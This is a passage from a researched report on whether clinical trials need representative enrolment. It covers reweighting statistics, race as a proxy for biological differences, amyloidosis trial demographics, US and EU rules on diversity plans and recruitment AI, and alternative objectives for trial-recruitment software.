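If a trial has enrolled the wrong mix, statisticians can weight each participant by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the trial. In the example, each person from A counts as 0.70 ÷ 0.95 = 0.74 of a participant and each person from B as 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = 6. The expected result is then 3.1 points, the correct average for the population.

But the results from 50 people now make up 30% of the estimate, which raises its standard error from about 2.5 points to nearly 3.9. That increase outweighs the 0.75 points of bias that reweighting removes, so the estimate becomes less accurate. With these effects and this mix, reweighting would improve accuracy only in a trial of more than about 15,000 people. A smaller trial would be enough if the groups' responses differed more.

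Statisticians can limit the loss of precision by reweighting only for characteristics that change the treatment's effect. If kidney function changes the effect and sex doesn't, correcting the balance of men and women adds noise for no gain. *Efficient transport and generalization of survival treatment effects* (2026) develops estimators that use knowledge of which characteristics matter to lower the variance when the outcome is survival time. It is hard to know which ones matter, though, because small trials are bad at revealing them.

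Reweighting fails if a group is absent from the trial, because no weight can make zero participants count as 30%. *Transporting results from a trial to an external target population* (2025) states the formal requirement that every kind of patient in the target population must have some chance of taking part. A trial filled entirely from group A, like the one in which software ranked patients by group average, would not meet this requirement.

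According to the National Academies' *Improving Representation in Clinical Trials and Research* (2022), Gilead enrolled only cisgender men and transgender women in its phase III trial of the pill Descovy for preventing HIV infection. It asked the FDA to approve the drug for cisgender women by extrapolating from two early studies of how the body processes it. The FDA excluded people at risk through receptive vaginal sex from the approved use because nobody had evaluated the drug's effectiveness for them.

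For groups that are present in a trial but very small, *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) proposes matching the trial sample to the target population on most characteristics and relaxing the match on those where the trial has too few people. This makes the estimate more stable, but it then describes a slightly different population from the one the researchers set out to study.

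Weights also cannot correct for differences between a trial and ordinary care. If coordinators phone participants every week, the participants may take their pills more reliably than they would without the calls. *Transporting results from a trial to an external target population* shows that the usual method then gives the wrong answer, even when the patients' characteristics match.

*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) treats better study design as the best remedy, with reweighting as a supplement or fallback. It also cites evidence that the bias from an unrepresentative trial can exceed that of a non-randomised study.

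### Do trials need to be representative at all?

In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, the epidemiologists Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) accept that opinion polls and public health applications may need representative samples, but argue that representativeness "is not a reasonable aim" for a scientific study. Immunologists, for example, choose very unusual hamsters rather than a typical sample, because uniform animals make it easier to see what a treatment does.

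The breast cancer drug trastuzumab offers a human example. It blocks a growth signal called HER2, which drives the 25–30% of breast cancers that have extra copies of the *HER2* gene. Msaouel and colleagues expect no benefit in patients without the extra copies. A trial that enrolled all breast cancer patients in their natural proportions would dilute the effect to about a quarter of its size in patients who have them, while a trial restricted to those patients would measure it directly. The restricted trial would represent the patients who should get the drug, though not breast cancer patients as a whole.

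Msaouel and colleagues also point out that no trial is a random sample of patients. People join because they went to a participating clinic, met the criteria and agreed. Applying the result to a new population assumes transportability, meaning that the difference between treatments is the same there because the relevant biology is shared. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* similarly holds that representativeness is not in itself a requirement for learning about cause and effect, but that a study's average will mislead if selection depends on something that modifies the effect.

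A follow-up, *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups* (Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher, 2014), extended the argument to differences between groups. The arithmetic partly supports this. The table compares three ways to recruit 1,000 people when group B is 30% of patients.

| Participants from A / B | Average before reweighting | Standard error after reweighting | Margin for B's own effect |
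|---|---|---|---|
| 950 / 50 | 3.85 points | 3.9 points | 22 points |
| 700 / 300 | 3.1 points | 2.5 points | 9 points |
| 500 / 500 | 2.5 points | 2.7 points | 7 points |

The equal split is unrepresentative, and its raw average is too low. But reweighting corrects the average with almost no drawback, and the trial provides more information about group B than a representative one would. Senn (2022) quotes a related point from the agricultural statisticians Yates and Cochran, who wrote in 1938 that "deliberate inclusion of sites representing extreme conditions may be of value".

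This supports enrolling extra people from a group whose response is in doubt, but not the 95:5 trial that a recruiter gets by taking whoever is easiest to enrol.

Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, argue that Rothman and colleagues conflate estimating a treatment's average effect in a particular population with understanding how the effect changes with circumstances. An unusual sample can be better for understanding how the effect changes. To estimate the average effect, researchers need either a sample that matches the population on the factors that influence the outcome, or separate knowledge of how common those factors are. Other characteristics can differ. Sikorski and colleagues add that matching is not enough if the treatment works through a different mechanism in the population than in the sample.

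Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) anticipated part of this reply in *When it comes to scientific inference*. They endorsed a commentator's complaint that the usual idea of external validity "confuses statistical inference with scientific inference". Describing a population is different from making a general statement about how a treatment works. The distinction is sound, but a phase III trial has to support decisions about real patients, so its users want both.

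The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, made the broadest case for representation in their 2022 report. Reduced generalisability was only one of seven harms of unrepresentative research they listed. Others were lost discoveries, loss of access to treatments and damage to trust. These other harms can occur even if a drug works equally well in everyone. For example, COVID-19 vaccine trials left out pregnant people, which the report suggests may have made them more hesitant to get vaccinated, although later data showed the vaccines were safe for them.

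The report's example of a discovery could support either side of the argument. A US heart study deliberately recruited a varied group to examine differences by race, sex and place. Researchers found that 2% of Black participants had one of two mutations associated with 40% lower LDL cholesterol. The mutations are rare in White people, and the finding helped lead to a new class of cholesterol drugs.

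The economic argument is weaker. The report estimates that better representation would be worth more than $40 billion in diabetes and $60 billion in heart disease if it reduced health disparities by 1%. That 1% is an assumption, and no study in the report measured how much changing trial enrolment would reduce disparities.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both have reason to want plenty of participants from any group in which the treatment's effect might differ. Msaouel and colleagues, who don't think trials need to be representative, say that enrolling too few minority patients "serves society poorly" when there is good reason to suspect an important difference. The decision is harder for a new drug, when nobody yet knows which patient characteristics matter. Broad enrolment then at least avoids leaving a group with no data.

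### Why race is a poor stand-in

Trials usually report race because it is easy to record, but race seldom changes a drug's effect by itself. The National Academies describe racial categories as socially constructed. Race may still be associated with something that affects how a drug works, such as a gene variant more common in people of certain ancestry, or the effects of poverty and discrimination on blood pressure.

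A group's average benefit can hide which patients a drug helps. A hypothetical drug helps people without a certain gene variant by 4 points and doesn't help carriers at all. If 40% of group B and 5% of group A are carriers, the average benefit is 2.4 points in B and 3.8 in A. A doctor who went by group would expect every patient in B to gain 2.4 points, but each would gain either 4 points or nothing. A trial could also match the population's racial mix exactly and still include too few carriers.

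The FDA approved the HIV drug efavirenz in 1998 after tests in the United States, but the results were a poor guide to side effects in Zimbabwe. This is because a variant of the *CYP2B6* gene that slows the body's breakdown of the drug is much more common there. Sikorski and colleagues cite research suggesting that changing the dose could largely solve the problem, and a genetic test would identify who needs the change better than race or nationality would.

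The best-established differences in these sources concern measurable features of the patient or the disease.

| Treatment | What may change its effect | State of the evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trastuzumab for breast cancer | Extra copies of *HER2* | Known | Msaouel and colleagues |
| Efavirenz for HIV | *CYP2B6* variant | Known for side effects | Sikorski and colleagues |
| Anticoagulants | Slower clearance by the kidneys and liver in old age | Known for risk of harm | National Academies |
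| Two classes of antidepressant | Sex | Suggested by some studies | National Academies |

For someone like Ruth, who is 74, kidney function may therefore be a better guide than age or race to the dose she can tolerate. Under-enrolled groups also don't always have different outcomes. Williams and colleagues note that trials under-enrol rural Americans but cite evidence that rural and urban participants have comparable outcomes.

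Recording race is still useful. If nobody has identified the relevant gene or circumstance, a difference between racial groups may be the first sign that one exists. Data on race are also necessary for judging whether access to trials is fair, which is a separate question from whether their results are valid.

### Who enrolled in the amyloidosis trials

Transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy, the disease for which Cleveland Clinic's software found a more racially mixed group of candidates, combines these problems. The gene variant V142I causes an inherited form of the disease and is found mainly in people of West African, Afro-Caribbean and Caribbean-Hispanic ancestry. *Demographic Representation in Clinical Trials for Transthyretin-Associated Cardiac Amyloidosis* (Ford, Amadi and colleagues, 2026) compared enrolment in completed studies with a US registry in which 24% of patients with the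 disease were Black.

| Phase III study | Participants | Black participants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTR-ACT (tafamidis) | 441 | 63 | 14% |
| Long-term safety of tafamidis | 1,728 | 159 | 9% |
| ATTRibute-CM (acoramidis) | 632 | 30 | 5% |
| ENDEAVOUR (revusiran) | 206 | 104 | 50% |

ENDEAVOUR enrolled people with the inherited form of the disease, which probably explains why half its participants were Black. The choice of which patients to study can evidently affect a trial's racial mix more than outreach can.

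Ford and colleagues' main result is that studies enrolled only 26% as many Black participants as expected from the registry. This probably overstates the shortfall in trials, because 8,134 of the 11,371 participants were in observational studies, and the calculation includes people of unknown race in the total but counts none of them as Black. For phase III and IV trials alone, the figure is 49%. The reported fall after 2017, from 29% to 12.5%, is even less reliable, because about two-thirds of the later participants were in two observational studies, one of which reported no data on race.

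The benchmark is imperfect too, because the registry draws on 20 mostly academic US centres, while many of the trials also recruited in Europe and Asia, where a smaller share of patients may be Black. A trial could therefore enrol well under 24% Black patients and still match the patients in the countries where it took place, but it would give US doctors little information about a large group of their patients.

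Ford and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients, particularly V142I carriers, have worse outcomes even after allowing for disease stage and income. This shows that carriers start from a higher risk, but not whether the drugs work differently in them. If a drug reduces deaths by the same proportion in everyone, carriers gain more in absolute terms, but if it acts less well on the variant protein, they could gain less.

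Enrolment figures alone cannot show whether a skewed trial gives the wrong answer. With 30 Black participants split equally between treatments and a risk near 20%, the margin of error for the treatment effect among them would be about 29 percentage points. But even if Black patients' benefit differed from everyone else's by 5 points, a trial in which they made up 5% of participants instead of 24% would shift the overall average by only about 1 point.

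The drugs' benefits may well carry over to populations that the main trials under-enrolled, if the drugs act on the variant protein much as they do on the normal one. Ford and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the benefits "cannot be generalized" to those populations. Researchers can study the drugs' action on the variant protein directly, and an early trial of tafamidis measured its effect on the protein in 35 people who had either V142I or the non-inherited form. Ford and colleagues also found that studies recorded the form of the disease inconsistently, so their own counts show how many participants were Black but not how many carried the variant.

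## What do regulators require of trial populations and of recruitment software?

US drug companies must report who enrolled in their trials, but no general US rule now in force makes them enrol a representative group. A 2022 law would require them to set enrolment goals, but it has not yet taken effect. Rules on AI only partly cover recruitment software, because regulators and legislators wrote most of them for other uses.

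### What US law requires today

FDA's *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024) describes two reporting duties that already apply to new drugs. While a trial is under way, the sponsor's annual report must break down the number of participants by age, sex and race. When the sponsor applies for approval, it must present the drug's safety and effectiveness by the same characteristics and identify any group that needs a different dose. The sponsor of the acoramidis trial would have had to report that 30 of the 632 participants were Black, but enrolling that number broke no rule.

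The 2022 law, the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, also requires sponsors of phase III and other pivotal drug trials to submit a Diversity Action Plan by the time they submit the protocol, according to Siddiqui and Livornese (2023), in *Under FDORA, FDA to Require Most Drug and Device Trials to Submit*. In the plan, the sponsor states its enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, and explains why it chose them and how it will meet them. Many medical device studies need a plan too. The law exempts expanded access, in which patients receive an unapproved drug outside a trial.

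The law's text, on the legal research website Counsel Stack, requires a plan only for trials that begin enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance on the plans. Until then, no trial needs one. Under the 2024 draft guidance, the FDA also would not expect a plan for a drug trial whose protocol it received during those 180 days, even if enrollment began later.

### How the guidance stalled

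Congress gave the FDA until the end of 2023 to issue draft guidance on clinical trial diversity. The agency missed that deadline, and Anna Eshoo, the congresswoman who sponsored the provisions, promised to hold it to account (Schneider, 2024, *FDA misses congressional deadline to update clinical trial diversity guidance*). The draft came out in June 2024, which made the final version due in June 2025.

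In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against federal diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. Days later, the FDA removed its draft guidance from its website without explanation. AJMC's *Why Cutting Trial Red Tape Won't Fix Clinical Trial Design* (2026) reports that the page returned after a court order in February 2025, with a disclaimer disputing "gender ideology". But Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues wrote in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (June 2026) that the FDA had not restored it. Both accounts could be right if the page was restored and then removed again, and Clinical Leader (2025) describes "yo-yo publishing" of the guidance. Either way, the legal position is the same, because a draft cannot start the 180-day clock.

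The FDA finalised a guidance on trial populations on 15 December 2025, but it is not the missing one. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) explains that it revises a 2020 guidance and responds to a different law, passed in 2017. It doesn't require Diversity Action Plans, so it should not trigger the 2022 law. It is also non-binding, as Becaris Publishing notes, so the consultants Miller and Yang (2026) overstate its force in *FDA Issues Final Guidance On Clinical Trial Participation* when they describe expectations that sponsors "must now operationalize".

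The December guidance drops the word "diversity" but covers more kinds of patient than the plans would. It advises sponsors not to exclude people automatically for being old, very thin or obese, or for having several illnesses, and to loosen their criteria as evidence about the drug accumulates. The FDA took a similar approach in its three cancer guidances of July 2026. The December document also recommends enrolling enough women to detect important differences from men, requiring fewer visits, and recruiting in places such as churches and barber shops. It suggests that a trial could start with a narrow group of lower-risk patients and expand if planned safety checks go well.

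In June 2026, the House passed a funding bill with an accompanying committee report that directs the FDA to continue implementing the law on Diversity Action Plans. Newberger and colleagues note that such reports lack the force of law, although agencies usually follow them, and that some sponsors have continued to submit plans voluntarily. *New Balance Between Scientific and Commercial Practicalities for Diverse Clinical Trials*, an article in DIA Global Forum, advises companies not to try to predict when enforcement will begin.

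### What the plans would involve

Under the 2024 draft, a sponsor's enrolment goals should generally match each group's share of US patients with the disease. A sponsor could aim higher for a group that might respond differently to the drug. Sponsors should also explain how they will track enrolment during the trial and what they will do if it falls behind. Suggested measures include help with transport, flexible visit times, fewer exclusion criteria, and choosing sites that serve diverse populations and have enrolled diverse participants before. Favouring sites with that record could work against a hospital that treats many patients from under-enrolled groups but has never run a trial.

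The FDA could waive the requirement if the number or distribution of patients made a plan impracticable, or if an emergency made a waiver necessary to protect public health. It would have 60 days to answer a request. An FDA official quoted in Citeline's *Clinical Trial Diversity Action Plan Waivers Will Be ‘Very Rare’* expected the agency to grant few. The agency might also publish information about waivers. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Issues Long-Awaited Diversity Action Plan Guidance* (2024) interprets this as a possible way to discourage requests.

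The penalties for missing a goal look weak. The law firm Reed Smith found it unclear how the FDA would enforce the requirement at all. According to Pink Sheet's *Clinical Trial Diversity Action Plans Required Under US Funding Bill*, the law does not let the agency order further studies after approval just because a trial fell short of its demographic goals. Citeline reports that sponsors who don't follow a plan can expect either a public meeting of outside advisers or a "post-marketing commitment". This is compatible with Pink Sheet's account because a commitment is a study that the sponsor agrees to do, though a company waiting for approval may find it hard to refuse.

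Publicity might have more effect. The draft encourages sponsors to post their goals and strategies, and Citeline's *Diversity Enrichment* suggests that posting them could amount to enforcement in practice. The law requires the FDA to report every year on whether trials met their goals, but the report gives only combined figures, so it need not reveal which companies missed theirs.

### Europe and the international standards

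The European Union already has a binding but less detailed requirement. Under its Clinical Trials Regulation, national authorities must consider whether a proposed trial's participants represent the population to be treated. The sponsor must justify any difference and explain the planned balance of ages and sexes. The regulation sets no numerical goals for race or ethnicity. The authorities make this assessment before recruitment starts, so a sponsor could pass with broad eligibility criteria and then use software that finds mostly younger patients.

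The United Kingdom's revised trial regulations took effect in April 2026. The government chose to encourage diversity through guidance instead of making it a legal duty.

The international standard for running trials has moved in the same direction. Regulators and industry bodies agreed on its latest version, ICH E6(R3), in January 2025. It asks sponsors not to exclude groups unnecessarily. It also asks them to select participants who represent the people the drug is meant to benefit, with exceptions for some early trials. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical principles for research, asks researchers to weigh the harm of excluding vulnerable people against the harm of including them, because exclusion can worsen existing disparities.

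None of these documents sets a number that a trial must reach, but the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, still encourage representative enrolment. RAPS's *Convergence* reports that officials from both agencies advised companies on it at a September 2026 meeting in Charlotte, North Carolina.

### Which AI rules apply to recruitment?

The FDA's main document on AI in drug development, a draft guidance from January 2025, covers AI that produces information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes AI used for "operational efficiencies", such as internal workflows, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

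The draft doesn't clearly place recruitment on either side of that line. A program that schedules coordinators' phone calls is probably operational. A matcher that changes who enrols could affect the trial's average result if the treatment works differently in the patients the matcher misses. A sponsor could argue that the matcher only lists candidates, and that the evidence about the drug comes later from the trial itself. Both readings are reasonable. Like other FDA guidance, the document is advisory.

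Where the draft does apply, it bases the level of checking on how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A coordinator can overrule a matcher's wrong flag, but when the matcher misses someone like Ruth, its output is in effect the final decision. A sponsor that assessed only the flagged patients would therefore underestimate the model's influence.

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Its list of high-risk uses includes software for recruiting employees and sorting emergency patients, but not software for recruiting trial participants. Trial recruitment software could still count as high-risk if it were also a medical device that needs outside certification. That depends largely on whether its maker intends it to guide diagnosis or treatment,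 or just to compare patient records with a trial protocol. The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, and a developer might argue that a recruitment tool qualifies.

The high-risk duties were originally due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A simpler duty, which matters more for consent assistants, requires chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers can meet this duty even if the chatbot plays down a side effect.

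Data-protection law applies to recruitment software whether or not the AI Act does. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a hospital needs a specific legal ground to process health records or data on ethnic origin, such as explicit consent or a research provision in national or EU law. A developer therefore also needs a legal ground to use ethnicity data to test whether a matcher misses more patients from one ethnic group.

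The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Staff who check the matcher's list don't review the patients the software left off, so hospitals may be wrong to assume that this check avoids the rule. It is uncertain whether losing the chance to hear about a trial is "similarly significant", and the answer might differ between a study of a mild rash and the last available trial for a patient with advanced cancer.

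The FDA's 2024 draft notes that organisations receiving US federal health funding must take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access to their programmes. A hospital that recruited only through an English-language chatbot could have trouble meeting that duty.

#### Where the two sets of rules meet

Ethics review comes closest to connecting the rules on trial populations with those on recruitment software. Before approving a trial, a US IRB must find that the selection of participants is equitable, and it can require changes or refuse approval. The MRCT Center's concern that administrative AI might fall outside an IRB's remit still applies to reviewing the software itself. But because the board has to judge selection, it has good reason to ask how a tool selects people and whether its makers have measured its sensitivity in different groups.

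A Diversity Action Plan could also connect the rules on trial populations with those on recruitment software. The sponsor would have to explain how it intends to meet its goals, so it might describe the model that ranks its sites. But the law requires only the goals, the reasons for them and the methods of meeting them. A sponsor could provide all three without testing whether its matcher misses more patients in one group than in another.

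### Enrolment goals are proxies too

A quota is a fixed number or share that a trial must reach. The goals in a Diversity Action Plan are softer, because the sponsor proposes them and can explain a shortfall, but a manager can still treat these goals as quotas. Miller and Yang recommend targets based on how common the disease is in each group, along with enrolment performance indicators that managers monitor alongside timelines and budgets. When managers track enrolment this way, the demographic mix becomes a proxy objective, just as speed does.

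#### The case for setting numbers

Speed is already measured, so a recruiter under pressure is likely to neglect anything that isn't. In the example of a thousand eligible patients, a goal of 30% from group B would have ruled out the ranking that enrolled nobody from B, but fewer people would have enrolled overall.

When FDA Commissioner Robert Califf announced the draft in 2024, he argued that trial participants should represent the patients who will use a product. Richard Pazdur, then head of the agency's cancer centre, said the plans might help sponsors think deliberately about their patients when designing a trial. A plan made that early can change the choice of sites, which is much harder once recruitment has started.

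Supporters of a legal duty can also point to years of voluntary effort. The FDA reviewed 72 products approved in 2011 and found that some sponsors had enrolled participants who matched the age and sex of people with the disease, but that racial minorities were under-enrolled. Siddiqui and Livornese describe the action plan, guidances and public campaign that followed. Congress still decided in 2022 that a legal duty was necessary. No one knows whether a duty would work better, because the FDA has never had one to enforce.

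#### How a trial can meet its goals and miss the point

The draft sets goals for a whole multinational study, not only for its US participants. At a 2024 meeting that Schneider reported on, Henry Bennett of the drug company Novartis asked whether patients in South Africa could help a company reach its goal for Black participants. A trial that needs 200 Black participants could enrol 190 of them at two hospitals in Johannesburg and meet its goal, even though Black patients in the United States had almost no access to it.

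The result may also be a poor guide for those patients. AgencyIQ's *External groups seek to chart course for global oncology trials* notes that standards of care differ between countries, which can affect a trial's results. Gene variants can matter too, as the efavirenz example shows. The draft does tell sponsors to consider the US population when choosing sites, so the FDA might object to such a plan. The industry groups PhRMA and BIO asked for clearer rules on balancing US and foreign enrolment, according to Citeline's *Industry Seeks Flexibility, Clarity On US FDA Clinical Trial Diversity Action Plan*.

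Sponsors could also balance one trial against another, because the draft asks for proportionate enrolment across a drug's whole programme, not in every study. Suppose a company runs two trials of 1,000 people each, one measuring hospital stays and the other how far patients can walk. If group B makes up 5% of the first and 55% of the second, its overall share is 30%, as planned. But the trial of hospital stays has only 50 people from B, too few to show much about them, and the 550 in the other trial don't help because it didn't measure hospital stays.

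Separate goals for each characteristic can hide a missing combination. This hypothetical trial meets its goals of 20% Black participants and 30% aged 75 or over:

| | Under 75 | 75 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Other participants | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Nobody in the trial is both Black and over 75. The draft advises sponsors to consider whether combinations of characteristics affect how patients respond to a drug, but its summary of the required goals lists race, ethnicity, sex and age group separately.

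The benchmark can be wrong. Schneider reports that Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group, found no standard source of data on patients' demographics, and too little information on how tumour markers vary between groups. If a sponsor can't find out who has the disease, the draft lets it use the make-up of the general population. For transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy, that could have set the enrolment goal for Black patients too low. About 14% of Americans are Black, compared with 24% of patients in the US registry for the disease. In a trial of 632 people, the goal would have been about 88 Black participants instead of 152. PhRMA and BIO reasonably want flexibility where reliable figures are missing, but that wouldn't make the benchmark more accurate.

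Goals for age, sex, race and ethnicity also leave out many other differences between patients. The draft lets sponsors consider income and location but doesn't require goals for them, or for frailty and other illnesses. A healthy 74-year-old who drives to appointments counts as much toward an age goal as Ruth would if she had weak kidneys and no car. Software that had to fill an age quota quickly would probably find the healthier person first, because she is more likely to meet the criteria and accept the extra visits.

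Francisco Beca, a doctor interviewed by AJMC, thinks the biggest gap in trial data is information on patients with several illnesses. He proposes simulating trials before enrolling anyone, and has a commercial interest in that solution as chief medical officer of QuantHealth. The gap is still real. Simulation might help a sponsor choose better eligibility criteria, but it can't itself enroll excluded patients.

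Even arguments for diversity sometimes rely on evidence about speed. The article in DIA Global Forum presents matching based on patient data as a way to reach people who would otherwise go unnoticed. It describes a trial in which alerts based on this matching brought in 64% of the randomised patients at 25 sites and shortened recruitment by two months. The matching may reach overlooked people, but faster recruitment is not evidence that it does.

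#### The objections

Trump's executive order described federal DEI programmes as illegal and immoral discrimination. The equivalent objection in trials would be that a person's race should not affect their chance of a place. A sponsor can often avoid this objection by opening more sites or approaching more people, without turning anyone away, but that is harder when places are scarce. Cleveland Clinic's heart trial filled up while as many as 23 confirmed candidates were still waiting, so reserving places for one group would have meant refusing people from another.

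The political disagreement is narrower than the fight over the guidance suggests. AJMC reports that congressional Republicans support the plans while distancing themselves from DEI. Martin Makary, Trump's first FDA commissioner of this term, defended diversity in trials, arguing that doctors need results from the populations they make recommendations for.

Rothman and colleagues raised the scientific objection that matching the population may be the wrong target. The FDA partly accepts this in its draft, which allows sponsors to over-enrol a group that might respond differently. But a company would lose the benefit of over-enrolment if it treated the population share as a ceiling, or stopped recruiting from a group once that group's goal was reached.

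King & Spalding also point out that the December guidance encourages sponsors to look for differences between groups but doesn't explain how the FDA will distinguish a real difference from chance. If a drug worked equally well in everyone, a trial that made 20 independent comparisons would still have a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference at the usual 5% threshold. A sponsor could therefore meet every enrolment goal and still mislead doctors about how well the drug works in the groups it had worked to include.

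## How could recruitment systems be given a better objective?

A sponsor can change what its software is set to improve, or it can change the conditions that make some patients harder to enrol. The hospital with 1,000 eligible patients can be used to compare the two. Group A has 700 of those patients and group B has 300. Staff have time to approach 400, and 30% of group A and 15% of group B enrol when asked.

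### Changing the order of the list

The simplest correction is a floor, a minimum share for each group within the ranking. Its effect depends on whether it applies to the people approached or the people enrolled. If B must make up 30% of the people approached, staff approach 120 people from B and enrol 18, the same as in random order. If B must make up 30% of the people enrolled, total enrolment falls to 92, and enrolling 120 people at that mix takes about 520 approaches.

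| Procedure | Approached (A / B) | Enrolled (A / B) | Total enrolled | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by group average | 400 / 0 | 120 / 0 | 120 | 0% |
| Random order | 280 / 120 | 84 / 18 | 102 | 18% |
| Floor of 30% on enrolment | 215 / 185 | 65 / 28 | 92 | 30% |
| Same floor, 520 approaches | 280 / 240 | 84 / 36 | 120 | 30% |
| Random order, B's rate raised to 25% | 280 / 120 | 84 / 30 | 114 | 26% |
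| Floor of 30%, B's rate raised to 25% | 264 / 136 | 79 / 34 | 113 | 30% |

A floor reduces total enrolment less if the software can still rank people within each group. In the earlier version where a quarter of B was more likely to enrol than half of A, staff who started with the people most likely to enrol in each group would enrol about 116 people, with B making up 30%. But the people in B who are most likely to enrol may be unusual for B. They might be the younger patients with cars, for example, and a count by group would not show this.

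Choosing at random within each group avoids this but yields 24 fewer participants in the example. Random order among all eligible patients is simpler, but it leaves B at 18%. It requires no data on race or age, so it avoids most of the legal and privacy problems of a group target, and it can't favour people based on a characteristic that nobody thought to record.

A target for a group's share is easy to game. Random order enrols 84 people from A and 18 from B. If staff stopped enrolling A at 42, B's share would rise to 30% even though no more people from B had enrolled. A sponsor therefore needs a target for the number of people from B as well as their share.

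Instead of a floor, the software can use a penalty. It scores each plan by expected enrolment and subtracts points for distance from the mix of people who have the disease. Someone has to decide how many participants a better mix is worth, and a small change in that figure can greatly change which plan scores highest. Suppose a plan earns one point per participant and loses 0.9 points for each percentage point by which B falls short of 30%. Approaching nobody from B scores 120 − 27 = 93, just above the 92 for the 30% mix. If the penalty rises to 1 point, the 30% mix scores higher, by 92 to 90. With this kind of penalty, no plan in between is ever best, whatever its size. Penalising the square of the shortfall allows compromises. At 0.04 points per squared percentage point, the best plan enrols about 100 people, some 20 of them from B.

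### Ranking sites for enrolment and diversity

*FRAMM* applies the penalty idea, in reverse, to the choice of trial sites, by adding a reward for diversity. Its neural networks take in up to four kinds of data on each site: basic facts about the doctor and patients, recent diagnoses, recent prescriptions, and past enrolment. Sites with more minority patients are more likely to have gaps in these data, so the model skips a missing kind instead of filling it with a guess. It then scores all the candidate sites together and picks the top few. The reward during training is:

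reward = enrolment score + λ × diversity score

The enrolment score subtracts the number of patients at rejected sites from the number at chosen sites, as in Srinivasa and colleagues' model, then divides by the total. The diversity score is the entropy of the racial mix, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of each of six groups, and it is highest when the shares are equal. The user sets λ, and a larger value gives diversity more weight.

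FRAMM's developers used IQVIA's records of 4,392 trials from 2016 to 2021 and 33,323 sites. FRAMM raised Hispanic enrolment by up to 14%, Black enrolment by up to 27% and Asian enrolment by up to 60% compared with choosing sites by predicted enrolment alone. Giving diversity more weight generally reduced total enrolment, but FRAMM achieved up to 9% more diversity than an earlier fairness method for the same enrolment.

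In one multiple sclerosis trial, FRAMM's five sites were 26% Black, compared with 18% for the sites chosen by Doctor2Vec, the enrolment-only model, and they also enrolled more patients. There seemed to be no trade-off between diversity and enrolment because Doctor2Vec had missed most of the best recruiters. FRAMM's sites enrolled 61 patients, while the five best recruiters enrolled 86. Doctor2Vec's forecasts were often poor. When the task was to pick five sites out of 20, it fell 53% short of the best possible enrolment, and FRAMM with no weight on diversity fell 51% short. A sponsor gives up less enrolment by considering diversity when its enrolment forecasts are this weak.

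FRAMM's diversity score has two faults as an objective. It uses entropy, which rewards equal shares of six racial groups regardless of how common the disease is in each. The racial percentages also appear to describe each site's patients rather than the people who enrolled. For example, a site in Birmingham, Alabama, enrolled 23 people and is listed as 67.7% White, but 67.7% of 23 is 15.6, which is not a whole number of people. If Black patients at a site enrol at half the rate of White patients, the real gain in diversity will be smaller than the reported one. FRAMM was tested only on past trials.

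Newer methods aim for the population's mix of groups instead of an even one. *Adaptive Recruitment Resource Allocation to Improve Cohort Representativeness in Participatory Biomedical Datasets* (Borza, Estornell and colleagues, 2024) measures the distance between the participants' mix and the population's with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ *c* ln(*c*/*p*), where *c* is a group's share of participants and *p* its share of the population. For the 1,000-patient hospital, the distance is 0.36 with ranking by group average, 0.04 with random order and zero at the 30% mix. In the paper's simulations, an algorithm reallocated recruitment effort among nine US health systems every quarter, and the resulting group of 10,000 was closer to the US population than one recruited equally from each system. However, some very small Pacific Islander groups ended up worse represented. The formula weights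 each group by its share of participants, so neglecting a tiny group adds little to the distance. The health systems also lacked usable demographic data for between 9% and 28% of their records.

A follow-up, *Computational strategic recruitment for representation and coverage* (Borza, Chen and colleagues, 2025), added a second goal of having enough people in every group. A perfectly proportionate sample of 1,000 Americans would include only 18 people aged 85 or over. When the researchers replayed recruitment to All of Us, a large US health database, across 50 sites, the algorithm brought 41 of 60 demographic groups into the target range, compared with 35 in the actual recruitment. But the method relied on recruitment effort moving freely between sites, and a few sites would have had to recruit about ten times as many people as they did.

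Sponsors can't use any of these methods without demographic data. *Optimising Recruitment and Sample Allocation in Multi-Site Rare Disease Studies* (2026) divides work among sites by capacity, cost and logistics, but its developers left out fairness constraints because they had no demographic data on individuals. Public statistics can partly fill the gap. *Using publicly available UK datasets to identify recruitment sites* describes three UK randomised trials that piloted the use of national figures on health, deprivation and ethnicity to choose sites. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) presents a method from policy research that comes closest to the real goal of a valid answer. Researchers state in advance how their sites might differ from the places where people will use the result, and the method chooses sites that protect the estimate against those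 differences.

### A trial that adjusted its invitations every week

The best real-world test of a better recruitment objective is NHS-Galleri, a randomised trial in England of a blood test for many cancers. Swanton, Bachtiar and colleagues (2025) report in *NHS-Galleri trial* that the trial invited about 1.5 million people aged 50 to 77 and enrolled 142,924 in ten and a half months. Screening trials of similar size took three to six years.

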